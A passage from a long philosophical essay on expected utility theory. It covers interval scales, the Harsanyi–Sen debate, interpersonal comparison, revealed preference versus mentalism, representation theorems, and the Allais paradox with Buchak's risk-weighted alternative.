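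The economist Geoffrey Hodgson sees a drawback in this breadth. He distinguishes the claim that people maximise their own payoffs, which many experiments have refuted, from the claim that they maximise utility. The second claim can accommodate altruism, but he considers it strictly unfalsifiable and useless as a causal explanation of behaviour. Hausman agrees with him about causal explanation. Whether the claim is unfalsifiable depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we fix the descriptions before anyone chooses, the axioms rule out many patterns of choice, including those Allais found. If we can add a new detail to the outcomes whenever someone's choices look inconsistent, Hodgson is right that almost no behaviour could count against the theory.

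Assigning larger utility numbers doesn't make anyone better off, either. When we changed the concert-goer's scale earlier, the utility of the front seat went from 1 to 30, but she would have enjoyed the concert just as much.

Cubing every expected utility leaves her ranking unchanged. The front seat stays at 1 and no ticket stays at 0, but the back seat drops from 0.7 to 0.343, so it now appears closer to no ticket than to the front seat. The cubed numbers aren't expectations, but they describe her preferences just as accurately. If someone insists that she chooses the gamble with the most utility, we can't tell from her choices which of the two quantities he means, because both rank the gambles the same way.

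We can get an interval scale from a ranking because we require the formula that represents it to be linear in the probabilities. *Expected Utility Hypothesis* (Machina, 2008) compares this with the ordinary theory of the consumer, where there is no risk. Suppose a shopper ranks baskets containing z₁ of bread, z₂ of cheese and z₃ of wine by the formula ln z₁ + 2 ln z₂ + 3 ln z₃. The product z₁z₂²z₃³ ranks them in the same order. But if we require a weighted sum of logarithms, the weights must be 1, 2 and 3 or a positive multiple of them, such as 2, 4 and 6. Requiring a sum fixes the proportions between the weights, just as requiring linearity in the probabilities fixes the relative sizes of the utility intervals between outcomes.

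### What a curved utility for money shows

Suppose Cara and Dev are each indifferent between $25 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If we assign utility 0 to nothing and 1 to $100, then $25 has utility ½ for both. Their utility curves rise as much over the first $25 as over the next $75.

Bernoulli would have said that money matters less to Cara and Dev the more of it they have. This may be true of Cara. Perhaps the first $25 buys her a dinner she badly wants, and she has no pressing use for the other $75. But Dev might value every dollar equally and take the $25 because he hates to gamble with money he could have had for certain. He would then have the same utility curve as Cara, even though his satisfaction grows in proportion to the money.

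We can't use the curve to distinguish between them because we drew it from their choices among gambles. The equation u(100) − u(25) = u(25) − u(0) restates that they are indifferent between a sure $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. It doesn't mean that going from $25 to $100 would please either of them as much as going from nothing to $25. To find that out, we would need other evidence, such as their answers when asked to compare the two improvements directly. The ordinalists doubted that such answers meant anything.

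### The case for a real quantity

These warnings concern what the construction can establish, and they don't show that utility measures nothing beyond preference. We can infer a cause from its effect. We read temperature from the height of a column of mercury, even though heat makes the mercury rise. Similarly, we might infer the strength of someone's desires from her choices among gambles, even though her desires produce those choices.

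Hausman's remark about infinitely many lotteries gives us some reason to look for a cause of preferences. Nobody has considered infinitely many lotteries one at a time. Yet if we ask our concert-goer about a 37% chance of the front seat, which she has never thought about, she may answer at once, and her answer may fit all her other preferences. A natural explanation is that she wants the front seat somewhat more than the back seat, wants either much more than no ticket, and allows for the odds. A few desires would then account for an unlimited number of preferences.

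The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes this view and treats the utility of an act as a measure of how strongly the agent desires to perform it. Its version of von Neumann's argument assumes that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, so by the theorem some function represents those preferences as expected utilities. The textbook adds the premise that this function is her "true" utility function, and concludes that a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The view needs this added premise, but the theorem can't support it, because cubing the number assigned to each lottery gives another representation of the same ranking. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue more generally that representation theorems can't tell us what utilities are, and that decision theory needs a firmer foundation.

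Others think that the quantity behind rational choice is goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of utility as a measure of how far an outcome is "preferred, or preferable" allows for this, since an outcome can be preferable without anyone preferring it. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that rational choices maximise an expectation of objective goodness, not of utility understood as a measure of how strongly the agent prefers things. He also describes a deliberately silly theory on which "preferring" A to B just means expecting more money from A. These "preferences" would automatically satisfy transitivity and independence, but utility would be redundant, because we could count the money instead. Similarly, if a rational preference is an expectation of greater goodness, it will satisfy those axioms, but we must already know how to measure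 goodness, and we can't learn how from the theorem.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1997) proposes happiness, which seems easier to measure. He holds that it is the ultimate objective of most people, if not all, and that they want money only as a means to it. But even if he is right, two people who care only about happiness may differ in how cautious they are about risking it. A person's choices between gambles reveal amounts of happiness, or strengths of desire, only if she weights those amounts by their probabilities and adds them up. If she is more cautious than that, the utility we infer from her choices will be a curved function of the quantity she cares about, as it was for Dev.

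### May we add utilities together?

This possible difference between utility and welfare matters for utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total welfare. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that seemed to derive utilitarianism from the axioms. Suppose each member of a society ranks lotteries in accordance with the axioms, and an observer's moral ranking of the same lotteries also satisfies them. Suppose also that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that her utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

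The proof is easiest to see with two people, Ann and Ben. We can describe any lottery by a pair of numbers, Ann's expected utility and Ben's. If two lotteries have the same pair, Ann and Ben are both indifferent between them, so the observer is too. Her utility therefore depends only on the pair. An even mixture of two lotteries has a pair halfway between theirs, because Ann's and Ben's utilities are linear. The observer's utility is also linear, so its value for the mixture is halfway between its values for the two lotteries. The same holds for every other proportion, and only a function of the form aU(Ann) + bU(Ben) + c has this property. If the observer also shares either person's preference whenever the other is indifferent, a and b are positive.

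The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the observer may not be adding up welfare. Suppose that welfare is a real quantity that we can compare between people. Suppose also that Ann and Ben are cautious about their own welfare, so that the utility we infer from each person's gambles is the square root of that person's welfare. The observer gives their utilities equal weight and must choose between two policies.

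| Policy | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Y | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Harsanyi's observer satisfies every condition of his theorem, but she would choose Y where a utilitarian would choose X. She adds up square roots of welfare instead of welfare itself, so her rule isn't utilitarian. It makes a gain count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off, which many people would find attractive.

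Harsanyi replied that utilities inferred from gambles do measure how much things matter to people, since a person will run a larger risk for something that matters more to her. This is the claim Sen disputed. Harsanyi also argued, correctly, that a society whose ranking is not linear in its members' utilities must violate either the axioms or the condition about indifference. However, the observer in the table violates neither.

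John Weymark reconstructed the exchange in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen Debate on Utilitarianism* (1991) and largely agreed with Sen. Preferences that satisfy the axioms always have other representations, as the cube showed. If we represent Ann's and Ben's preferences by the squares of their utilities, the observer's formula becomes a sum of square roots, although nobody's preferences have changed. We get a plain sum only because we chose linear scales for everyone. To support utilitarianism, Harsanyi's theorem therefore needs the further premise that the linear utilities, and not their squares or cubes, measure welfare.

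In defense of the premise, a supporter of Harsanyi can fairly ask how anyone would find out the welfare levels of 100 and 36, which the table stipulated. Perhaps our only precise idea of amounts of welfare comes from how we weigh one good against another. If so, choices under risk are a reasonable source for that idea, because they require people to do such weighing. The philosopher John Broome made an argument of this kind in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Ng would presumably answer that we can ask people how happy they are.

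### Comparing one person with another

Harsanyi's sum also needs weights. If we double Ann's scale, we must halve her weight to keep the observer's ranking the same, so equal weights for Ann and Ben mean nothing until we have matched a unit on her scale with a unit on his. We can't match the units from Ann's and Ben's separate preferences alone. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote of adding up different people's happiness that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Binmore (2009) quotes the remark in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, but agrees with Harsanyi that if such comparisons made no sense, rational ethics would have little or no content.

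Harsanyi thought that what economists call extended preferences could supply the comparison. We form these preferences by imagining living in someone else's circumstances with her body, values and tastes. If I would rather have Ann's circumstances and characteristics than Ben's, perhaps Ann is better off than Ben. But you might rather be Ben, and then we would need a reason to go by my preference rather than yours. Harsanyi and the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm argued that we can't disagree in this way if the alternatives are described fully enough. Kolm reasoned that if we add whatever causes two people's preferences to differ to the description of what they are choosing between, nothing remains to make them disagree.

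Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, rejects this argument with the help of a simple utility function. Suppose your preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, change with your age, t, so that comfort matters more as you get older:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Dividing U by t/100 gives another function, V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e. At any given age, t/100 is a fixed positive number, so V ranks every combination of comfort and excitement exactly as U does. Here are the values of both functions for a life with 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, using base-10 logarithms.

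| Age | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 80 | 1.8 | 2.25 |

U rises with age and V falls, so we can't infer from either function whether you like getting older. Your age affects your preferences here, and the functions represent only your preferences about comfort and excitement.

The distinction is harder to maintain when the same thing both causes a preference and is an object of it. Suppose comfort is addictive, so that your present level of comfort replaces your age in the formula. When you have 60 units of comfort, you prefer 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement, but when you have only 40 units of comfort, your preference is reversed. We can't learn which life is better overall by evaluating each with the preferences you would have while living it. By that method, U makes the two lives equal, while V puts the life with less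 comfort well ahead. The answers conflict because the method compares numbers from two different rankings, and neither function contains any information about how to do that.

Broome finds an actual case of the mistake in a 1978 paper on addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. In a simplified version, someone drinks an amount w₁ of whisky today, and tomorrow ranks combinations of whisky, w₂, and bread, b₂, by w₁w₂ + b₂. Yaari assumed that a change is good for her if it raises her utility at one time and doesn't lower it at any other. More whisky today raises tomorrow's number, so it seems to benefit her tomorrow. But w₂ + b₂/w₁ represents the same preferences, and more whisky today lowers it. She may not care tomorrow how much she drank today. (Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.)

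Harsanyi's argument has the same flaw. A single function can cover everybody's extended preferences if it includes all the causes that shape the preferences of the person doing the comparing. But it contains a separate ranking for each set of causes, so it doesn't show that people agree. Broome, for example, would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's. He knows that as an adviser he wouldn't care about adding to knowledge, but he cares about it now, and he can't escape his own values by imagining a life without them. He expects an adviser would have the opposite preference.

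Another argument also leads to Harsanyi's conclusion. If I had all of Ann's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left, so her life would be exactly as good for me as it is for her. The same is true for everyone, so if people always prefer what would be better for them, they must all have the same extended preferences. Broome accepts everything but the last step. Ann's life can't go better than Ben's just because I prefer it, so my preference would have to follow some independent fact about their lives, and I could be wrong about that fact. At most, the argument could show that rational, well-informed people would agree. He doubts even this, because life contains different kinds of goods, and he thinks an academic and a financial adviser can weigh knowledge against luxury differently without either being mistaken. He is sure we can often tell who is better off, but he thinks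 we must judge this by something other than preferences.

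## Does a utility function describe anything inside the agent?

Once we know the back seat has a utility of 0.7 for our concert-goer, we can predict which gambles over tickets she will accept. These predictions may come true whether or not anything in her mind corresponds to the number. Economists and philosophers have mostly argued about this in terms of preferences, because utilities represent preferences. Supporters of revealed preference disagree with those who think a preference is a state of mind that leads to the agent's choices.

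### Preferences as patterns of choice

The economist Paul Samuelson tried in 1938 to rid consumer theory of "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He derived the standard results about demand from the assumption that someone who chooses one batch of goods over another does not also choose the second over the first. Guala notes in *Preferences* that scholars now dispute whether Samuelson wanted to reduce preferences to behaviour, but many economists read him that way. On their reading, "she prefers tea to coffee" means that she takes tea, or would take it, when she could have either.

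In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) thinks the best motive for this view is generality rather than suspicion of mental states. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from duty or after long calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. If the choices are consistent, an economist can apply the theory without settling that disagreement. Researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons, and have begun to fit utilities to the choices of language models.

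But choices alone don't reveal preferences. In Guala's example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent believes both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences. We can tell their preferences apart if we know what each man believes, but a strict behaviourist hoped to avoid mental states such as beliefs. She can't define beliefs by choices either, because she would first need to know the preferences. The same difficulty arose earlier, when Amy left the lost dog alone.

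Thoma accepts part of this objection. An economist has to describe the options as the agent sees them, so Tony's options tonight don't include a meal at Vesuvio. She thinks the economist can concede this about beliefs and still treat preferences as patterns in the agent's choices among those options.

### Can players' choices define their payoffs?

Binmore applies revealed preference to games, where the result of each player's choice depends on what the others do. His favourite case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Adam and Eve each choose between two strategies, Dove and Hawk, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are utilities, with Adam's listed first.

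| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each player does better with Hawk whatever the other does, yet both would rather end up with two Doves than with two Hawks. Binmore replies to people who conclude that rational players could choose Dove that they have misunderstood the payoffs. To fill in the table, we first ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. If he would choose Hawk, we write a larger payoff for Hawk in that column. We then fill in the other column by asking what he would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Hawk. If he would choose Hawk in both cases, a consistent Adam will also choose Hawk when he doesn't know Eve's choice. Saying that he does so because Hawk has the higher payoff would repeat the causal utility fallacy.

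Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, agrees that rational players choose Hawk, and that if someone chose Dove, the table must have left out something that mattered to them. But he denies that the players' choices in the game can define its payoffs. If the theory is right, we'll only ever see Adam and Eve play Hawk, so we can't observe how they rank the outcomes they never reach. Neither of them gets to choose among the four outcomes anyway, since Adam chooses only a row and Eve only a column.

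Binmore's questions avoid this problem by giving Adam a different decision, in which he already knows Eve's move. Lehtinen objects that Binmore is changing the game while analysing it, which Binmore himself tells game theorists not to do. If we may consider choices that the players don't face, we should also admit that both players would choose both playing Dove over both playing Hawk.

Binmore could fairly answer that he asks his questions before the analysis begins, to find out what the payoffs are. But then the prediction that Adam plays Hawk isn't true by definition. It depends on assuming that he will choose in the game as he would have chosen if he had known Eve's move. A natural explanation is that Adam has the same preferences in both situations. Lehtinen thinks we should understand payoffs this way, as representing preferences that the players already have.

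### Preferences as attitudes or dispositions

Mentalists hold that a preference is an attitude that helps to cause choice. In a 2012 book, Hausman calls it a total comparative evaluation. The concert-goer prefers the front seat to the back seat if she judges it better after considering everything that matters to her. Tony's case is easy to describe on this view, because he can judge Vesuvio the better restaurant and still go elsewhere. People can also have preferences about things they will never choose between, as Marty does about whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico.

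Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended a less demanding version in 2016. They are functionalists, who identify mental states by what those states do. A belief represents some feature of the world for the agent, and a preference motivates her to act. If something in her plays the second role, it is a preference, whether or not she feels anything or could describe it. (They allow that there may be more to a mental state than its role.)

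Guala suspects this solution is too easy, because if mentalism amounted to so little, economists would have no reason to fight over it. He thinks they are arguing about how much psychology to bring into economics. Behavioural economists want to study what goes on in people's heads when they form preferences, and their opponents want to keep that study separate from the theory of choice. Functionalism can't settle this dispute, since its main appeal was that it would let us understand a mind without examining its underlying mechanisms.

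Guala himself thinks preferences are dispositions whose effects depend on the agent's beliefs. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, and Tony still prefers Vesuvio on the night he eats at Bella Napoli. A disposition also has a cause, which can differ from case to case. Guala compares "preference" to "force" in physics, a general term that covers both gravitation and electromagnetism, each with its own theory.

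A committee is a good test of the idea because it can have preferences without having a mind. Suppose one member ranks A first, B second and C third, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, the committee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A single person might have the same cyclic preferences for a psychological reason, such as ignoring differences too small to notice, but we need the voting rule to explain the committee's.

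Guala admits that his disagreement with Dietrich and List is partly about words. Both sides think that preferences are distinct from choices and help explain them, and that different things can underlie preferences in different agents. Guala is more doubtful that one psychological theory could cover every agent to whom economists apply the theory of choice. Neither view implies that utility measures an inner quantity. Cara and Dev were disposed to accept the same gambles, but for different reasons.

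### Is decision theory a refinement of common sense?

Mentalism is attractive mainly because it seems to let decision theorists explain choices as we do in everyday life. I want coffee, I believe the mug in front of me contains coffee, and so I drink from it. My desire and belief cause me to drink, and they are also my reasons for drinking. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis described decision theory as a systematic version of "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

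Thoma argues that everyday explanations of action don't match those of decision theory. In the everyday explanation, I simply want coffee. In decision theory, an outcome has to include everything I care about, so my preference is for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when I'm not running late, with enough left for my flatmate, and so on. If such preferences are mental states, I must have an enormous number of very detailed attitudes. This is hard to believe of someone who reaches for a mug without thinking, and Thoma doubts it even of people who act deliberately and for good reasons.

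The detailed preference also makes a poor explanation. If I tell you I preferred one fully described morning to another, you still don't know which details moved me. Thoma therefore sides with the economists about preferences, though she wants the everyday explanations too. She recommends treating preferences as a summary of choices, then looking for broader desires that would explain the pattern. If I usually drink coffee but leave the last cup when my flatmate hasn't had any, you can infer that I like coffee and care about her. These desires are real mental states, and the ranking of complete outcomes helped you find them.

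A mentalist can reply that people can have attitudes to outcomes they have never thought about, just as the concert-goer had a ready answer about a 37% chance of the front seat without having considered it before. But we explained her answer by a few broad desires, much as Thoma recommends.

### One set of preferences, two sets of beliefs

If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, the agent maximises expected utility relative to exactly one probability function. This result seemed to offer a way out of the behaviourist's circle, but it does not by itself show that the probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief.

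Zynda (2000) showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that this doesn't follow. The walker with the umbrella illustrates his argument. In our first description of her, she believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.4 that it will stay dry, and she ranks her options by expected utility.

We can also describe her by replacing each probability p in the first description with b, which is 9p + 1. Her degree of belief in rain becomes 6.4, and in dry weather 4.6. These are not probabilities. One or the other is certain to happen, which gives "rain or dry weather" a b of 10, but the separate values for rain and dry weather add up to 11.

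We also need a new rule for combining beliefs with utilities. For each state of the weather, we multiply the outcome's utility u by b and then subtract u, which gives bu − u. We add up these values for each option and choose the option with the highest total.

| Option | Expected utility, using p | New rule, using b |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 | (32 − 5) + (23 − 5) = 45 |
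| Leave it at home | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | (0 − 0) + (46 − 10) = 36 |

The new totals are always nine times the old ones, because (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, so the two descriptions agree about every choice the walker could make. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that the walker's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that she combines them with utilities in the usual way, and we can't establish either assumption from her preferences.

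Perhaps the two descriptions don't conflict. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper on the philosopher Edward Elliott's website, compares them to two ways of recording length. If we lay a two-metre board and a three-metre board end to end, we add the numbers to get five metres. We could instead record a length of x metres as 10ˣ. We would then record the boards as 100 and 1,000, and multiply these to get 100,000 for the pair. We would have to rewrite the laws of physics to suit the new numbers, but the boards would be the same. Similarly, b with its special rule may describe the same state of mind as p with the usual one. This seems right for Zynda's example, since we designed the rule to undo the rescaling.

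Other alternatives are harder to dismiss. Suppose the walker believes in rain only to degree 0.3, but everything matters twice as much to her when it rains and 4/7 as much when it is dry. Being dry under her umbrella then has utility 10 in rain and 20/7 in dry weather. Taking the umbrella is still worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20/7 = 5, and leaving it at home is still worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 40/7 = 4. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats this as a different psychology, not a different notation, because no rescaling of the original utilities could turn a single 5 into both 10 and 20/7. Savage's theorem excludes this walker only by assuming that the state of the world doesn't change how much an outcome matters.

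Scientists often prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit their data, and we could choose between the two walkers in the same way, by supposing that an outcome has the same utility in all weathers. But this reason doesn't come from the theorem, and other evidence could outweigh it. If the walker told us that she thought rain unlikely and that everything felt more important on wet days, we should probably believe the more complicated description. Simplicity is also a good reason to write p instead of 9p + 1, but if those are two notations for the same beliefs, we learn nothing about her mind by choosing the simpler one.

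Zynda suggested that if we want to be realists about degrees of belief, we should count as real only what all the alternative representations share. Readers usually take this to mean the agent's ranking of events by likelihood. It would be a fact that she thinks rain more likely than dry weather, but not that she thinks it much more likely. Even the ranking is in doubt if we allow the representation in which the walker's utilities change and she thinks rain less likely than dry weather.

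Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that the sizes of the differences between degrees of belief matter, as well as their order. You would immediately choose a bet that 2 + 2 = 4 over a bet that George W. Bush is an alien. You might need longer to choose between a bet that Bush is an alien and a bet that Dick Cheney is. They think the extra time is presumably due in part to how close your degrees of belief are in the second case, and an ordering alone can't express that closeness.

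### From representation to psychology

Decision theorists have wanted representation theorems to define degrees of belief and utilities, and also to justify the advice to maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can do neither, because representing something in a certain way doesn't make it that way. For example, we could represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* traces some of the confusion about Ramsey's work to a failure to separate measuring degrees of belief and utilities from justifying claims about them.

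They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and believes that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers, and carries out, a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his beliefs and desires. Objecting that no one could be in such a state requires a further claim about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, which the theorem doesn't contain.

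Meacham and Weisberg then consider filling the gap with an empirical claim that people satisfy the axioms and that the theorem's numbers describe their attitudes. This conflicts with a good deal of evidence. Some people drive three miles further for cheaper petrol and spend more on the extra fuel than they save. Many will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could reconcile these choices with the claim by saying that people take special pleasure in certain bargains. But if we count every impulse and bias as part of utility, utility is just whatever remains of a preference after we have allowed for belief, and it is trivial that people maximise it.

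Psychologists have other theories, no more complicated in kind, that predict human choices better, which weakens the defence that this theory is approximately true of people. Meacham and Weisberg object to another defence, that the theory would be true of people if they satisfied the axioms. No one has studied such people, they argue, and such people might have reached their orderly preferences in many ways. The defence is like claiming that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, which we have no evidence for or against.

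The remaining option is to define an agent's utilities as whatever the theorem assigns to her. This avoids any conflict with psychology, but most people would then have no utilities, because their preferences violate the axioms. Those who did have utilities would maximise expected utility by definition, so they could never fail to follow the advice to maximise it.

Some philosophers accept something close to this definition. In a 1993 book, Patrick Maher called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences", and Zynda adopted the idea. If Maher is right, Holmes poses no problem, because his preferences haven't changed and the same interpretation still fits them. The interpretation was never meant to describe a separate state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg reply that even those who don't believe in inner quantities need a reason to go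 on using this device if another fits people's choices better. An interpreter might have such a reason, since she may want to show how far someone's choices make sense and not only predict them. But she would first have to show that choices which violate the axioms don't make sense.

### Can a theorem tell us to maximise?

People often argue that we ought to maximise expected utility because our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and the theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser.

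Meacham and Weisberg use the example of a man called Jones to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Given what Jones actually believes and wants, drinking the glass of malt whisky in front of him has the highest expected utility of his options, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. His preferences may still satisfy every axiom, because they may be exactly those of a puritan who maximises expected utility. Jones then satisfies the premise but fails to maximise his own expected utility. To rule out this case, we would have to add the premise that the utilities we infer from a person's preferences are the ones she really has, and Holmes was a counterexample to that.

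David Christensen tried to repair the argument, as it applies to degrees of belief, by adding a rule. If you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. A mismatch like Holmes's is then possible but irrational. However, the rule depends only on which belief is stronger. Suppose that A and B have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75. If we replace each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, we get 0 and 2, which are in the same order and so would lead to the same preference between the prizes. Someone could therefore follow Christensen's rule with degrees of belief that aren't probabilities. As with Zynda's b, one could answer that these are the same beliefs on another scale, but we would then need an account of what makes them the same.

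A more modest conclusion is that we ought to act as if we maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that this only repeats the premise that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, which the theorem gives no new reason to accept.

Meacham and Weisberg would rather defend maximising expected utility directly, by weighing its advantages and testing it against our judgements about cases, as philosophers do with moral principles. A mentalist can defend it this way, because she thinks that we have desires of various strengths and can ask how we should act on them. Someone who thinks that utilities only summarise preferences can't, so she has to argue that the axioms themselves are requirements of rationality.

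## Must a rational agent obey the independence axiom?

Independence makes utility linear in the probabilities, so a defender of expected utility needs it more than any other axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list it among their axioms. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, credits it to Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and John Nash, who each proposed it independently around 1950. Samuelson had fiercely criticized expected utility as a description of how people take risks, but he defended it as a norm once he became convinced that a rational person would satisfy independence.

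### Prizes that never arrive together

Nothing like independence holds for ordinary baskets of goods. You may prefer beer to milk, but prefer milk to beer if you already have a bowl of cereal, because milk and cereal complement each other. Samuelson argued in 1952 that the prizes of a lottery can't interact in this way. Suppose a coin toss gets you cereal on tails and either beer or milk on heads. You will never have the cereal with the milk, so the cereal gives you no reason to choose milk as the prize for heads.

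This rules out one way in which prizes could affect each other's value, but perhaps not every way. A buyer might care how bad the worst prize is, or how far apart the prizes are, and these features depend on all the prizes even though she will receive only one. Samuelson's argument works for someone who cares only about what she ends up with. The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent may also care about these features of the gamble.

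Savage argued for a similar axiom with the example of a businessman considering buying a property. The man thinks the next presidential election matters to his decision. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. Savage concluded that he should buy now, without knowing the result, and called this reasoning the sure-thing principle.

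People don't always reason this way. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir described exceptions in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992). Someone who has good reasons to accept an offer if an event happens, and different reasons to accept it if it doesn't, may still turn it down while she doesn't know. For example, a student might book a holiday to celebrate if she passed an exam, or to console herself if she failed, yet put off booking until she hears the result. Her delay is hard to defend if it costs her money.

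Savage's counterpart to the independence axiom assumes more than the businessman's reasoning does. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used the principle only informally, to motivate this axiom and one other. If two acts have the same result when some event doesn't happen, the axiom requires their ranking to stay the same when we replace that shared result with any other. To get from the principle to the axiom, we must add that once the agent learns that the event has happened, her preference doesn't depend on what she would have received otherwise. This also seems reasonable, since she can no longer receive the other prize.

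### Allais's two choices

Allais presented his counterexample at a conference in Paris in 1952. In a version with dollars, someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. She must say whether she prefers the certain million or the near-certain gamble in the table below and, separately, which of the two long shots she prefers.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
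| Certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Near-certain gamble | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% long shot | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 10% long shot | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose the certain million and the 10% long shot. They take the million because the gamble carries a 1% risk of leaving with nothing. With either long shot, they will probably leave with nothing, so they may as well accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize.

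No utility function fits both choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers the certain million to the near-certain gamble, then

u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.89 × u(1 million),

and so 0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million). But if she prefers the 10% long shot to the 11% one, then 0.10 × u(5 million) > 0.11 × u(1 million), which is a contradiction. The argument holds whatever the two utilities are, so we can't explain the choices by supposing that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot.

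In the table, the certain million and the near-certain gamble pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do the two long shots. Independence therefore requires her to choose by the first eleven tickets alone, where each choice is between a sure million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If she prefers the sure million on those tickets, independence requires her to choose the certain million and the 11% long shot. If she prefers the gamble, it requires the near-certain gamble and the 10% long shot.

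Savage at first chose as Allais expected. He then arranged the prizes by ticket number, decided that the last 89 tickets were irrelevant, and concluded that he preferred the 11% gamble. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he wrote that in reversing his preference he had "corrected an error".

Suppose someone sticks to the Allais pattern. If she would want the sure million in both cases on learning that her ticket was one of the first eleven, her choice of the 10% long shot violates the sure-thing principle itself, because she would prefer the 11% long shot if she learned this and would have no preference if she learned that her ticket wasn't one of them. She could avoid the violation by wanting the million in one case and the gamble in the other, but then a prize she can no longer win would be affecting her choice.

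I think her better answer is that the news would change the gamble. Before the draw, neither long shot guarantees her anything. Once she knows her ticket is one of the first eleven, she can have a million for certain, and she may value that certainty. This answer is coherent, but it means her preference will change if the news arrives, and critics argue that such changes lead to self-defeating plans when an agent makes several choices in sequence.

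### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Allais thought a rational person may care about the spread of a gamble's utilities as well as their average. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak developed another theory for people who care about risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her theory in its entry on rivals to expected utility. An agent has utilities, probabilities and a risk function r, where r(p) is the weight the agent gives to a benefit she will receive only with probability p. The function never decreases as p rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

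To evaluate a gamble, we list its outcomes from worst to best. The agent is certain of getting at least the worst one, so we start with its utility. For each better outcome, we add the increase in utility over the one before, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that outcome. For three outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, the risk-weighted value is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

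If r(p) = p, this formula is just expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is more cautious and gives a weight of only ¼ to a benefit she has an even chance of receiving.

Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that r(p) = p².

| Option | Risk-weighted calculation | Risk-weighted value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
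| Near-certain gamble | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 11% long shot | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 10% long shot | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

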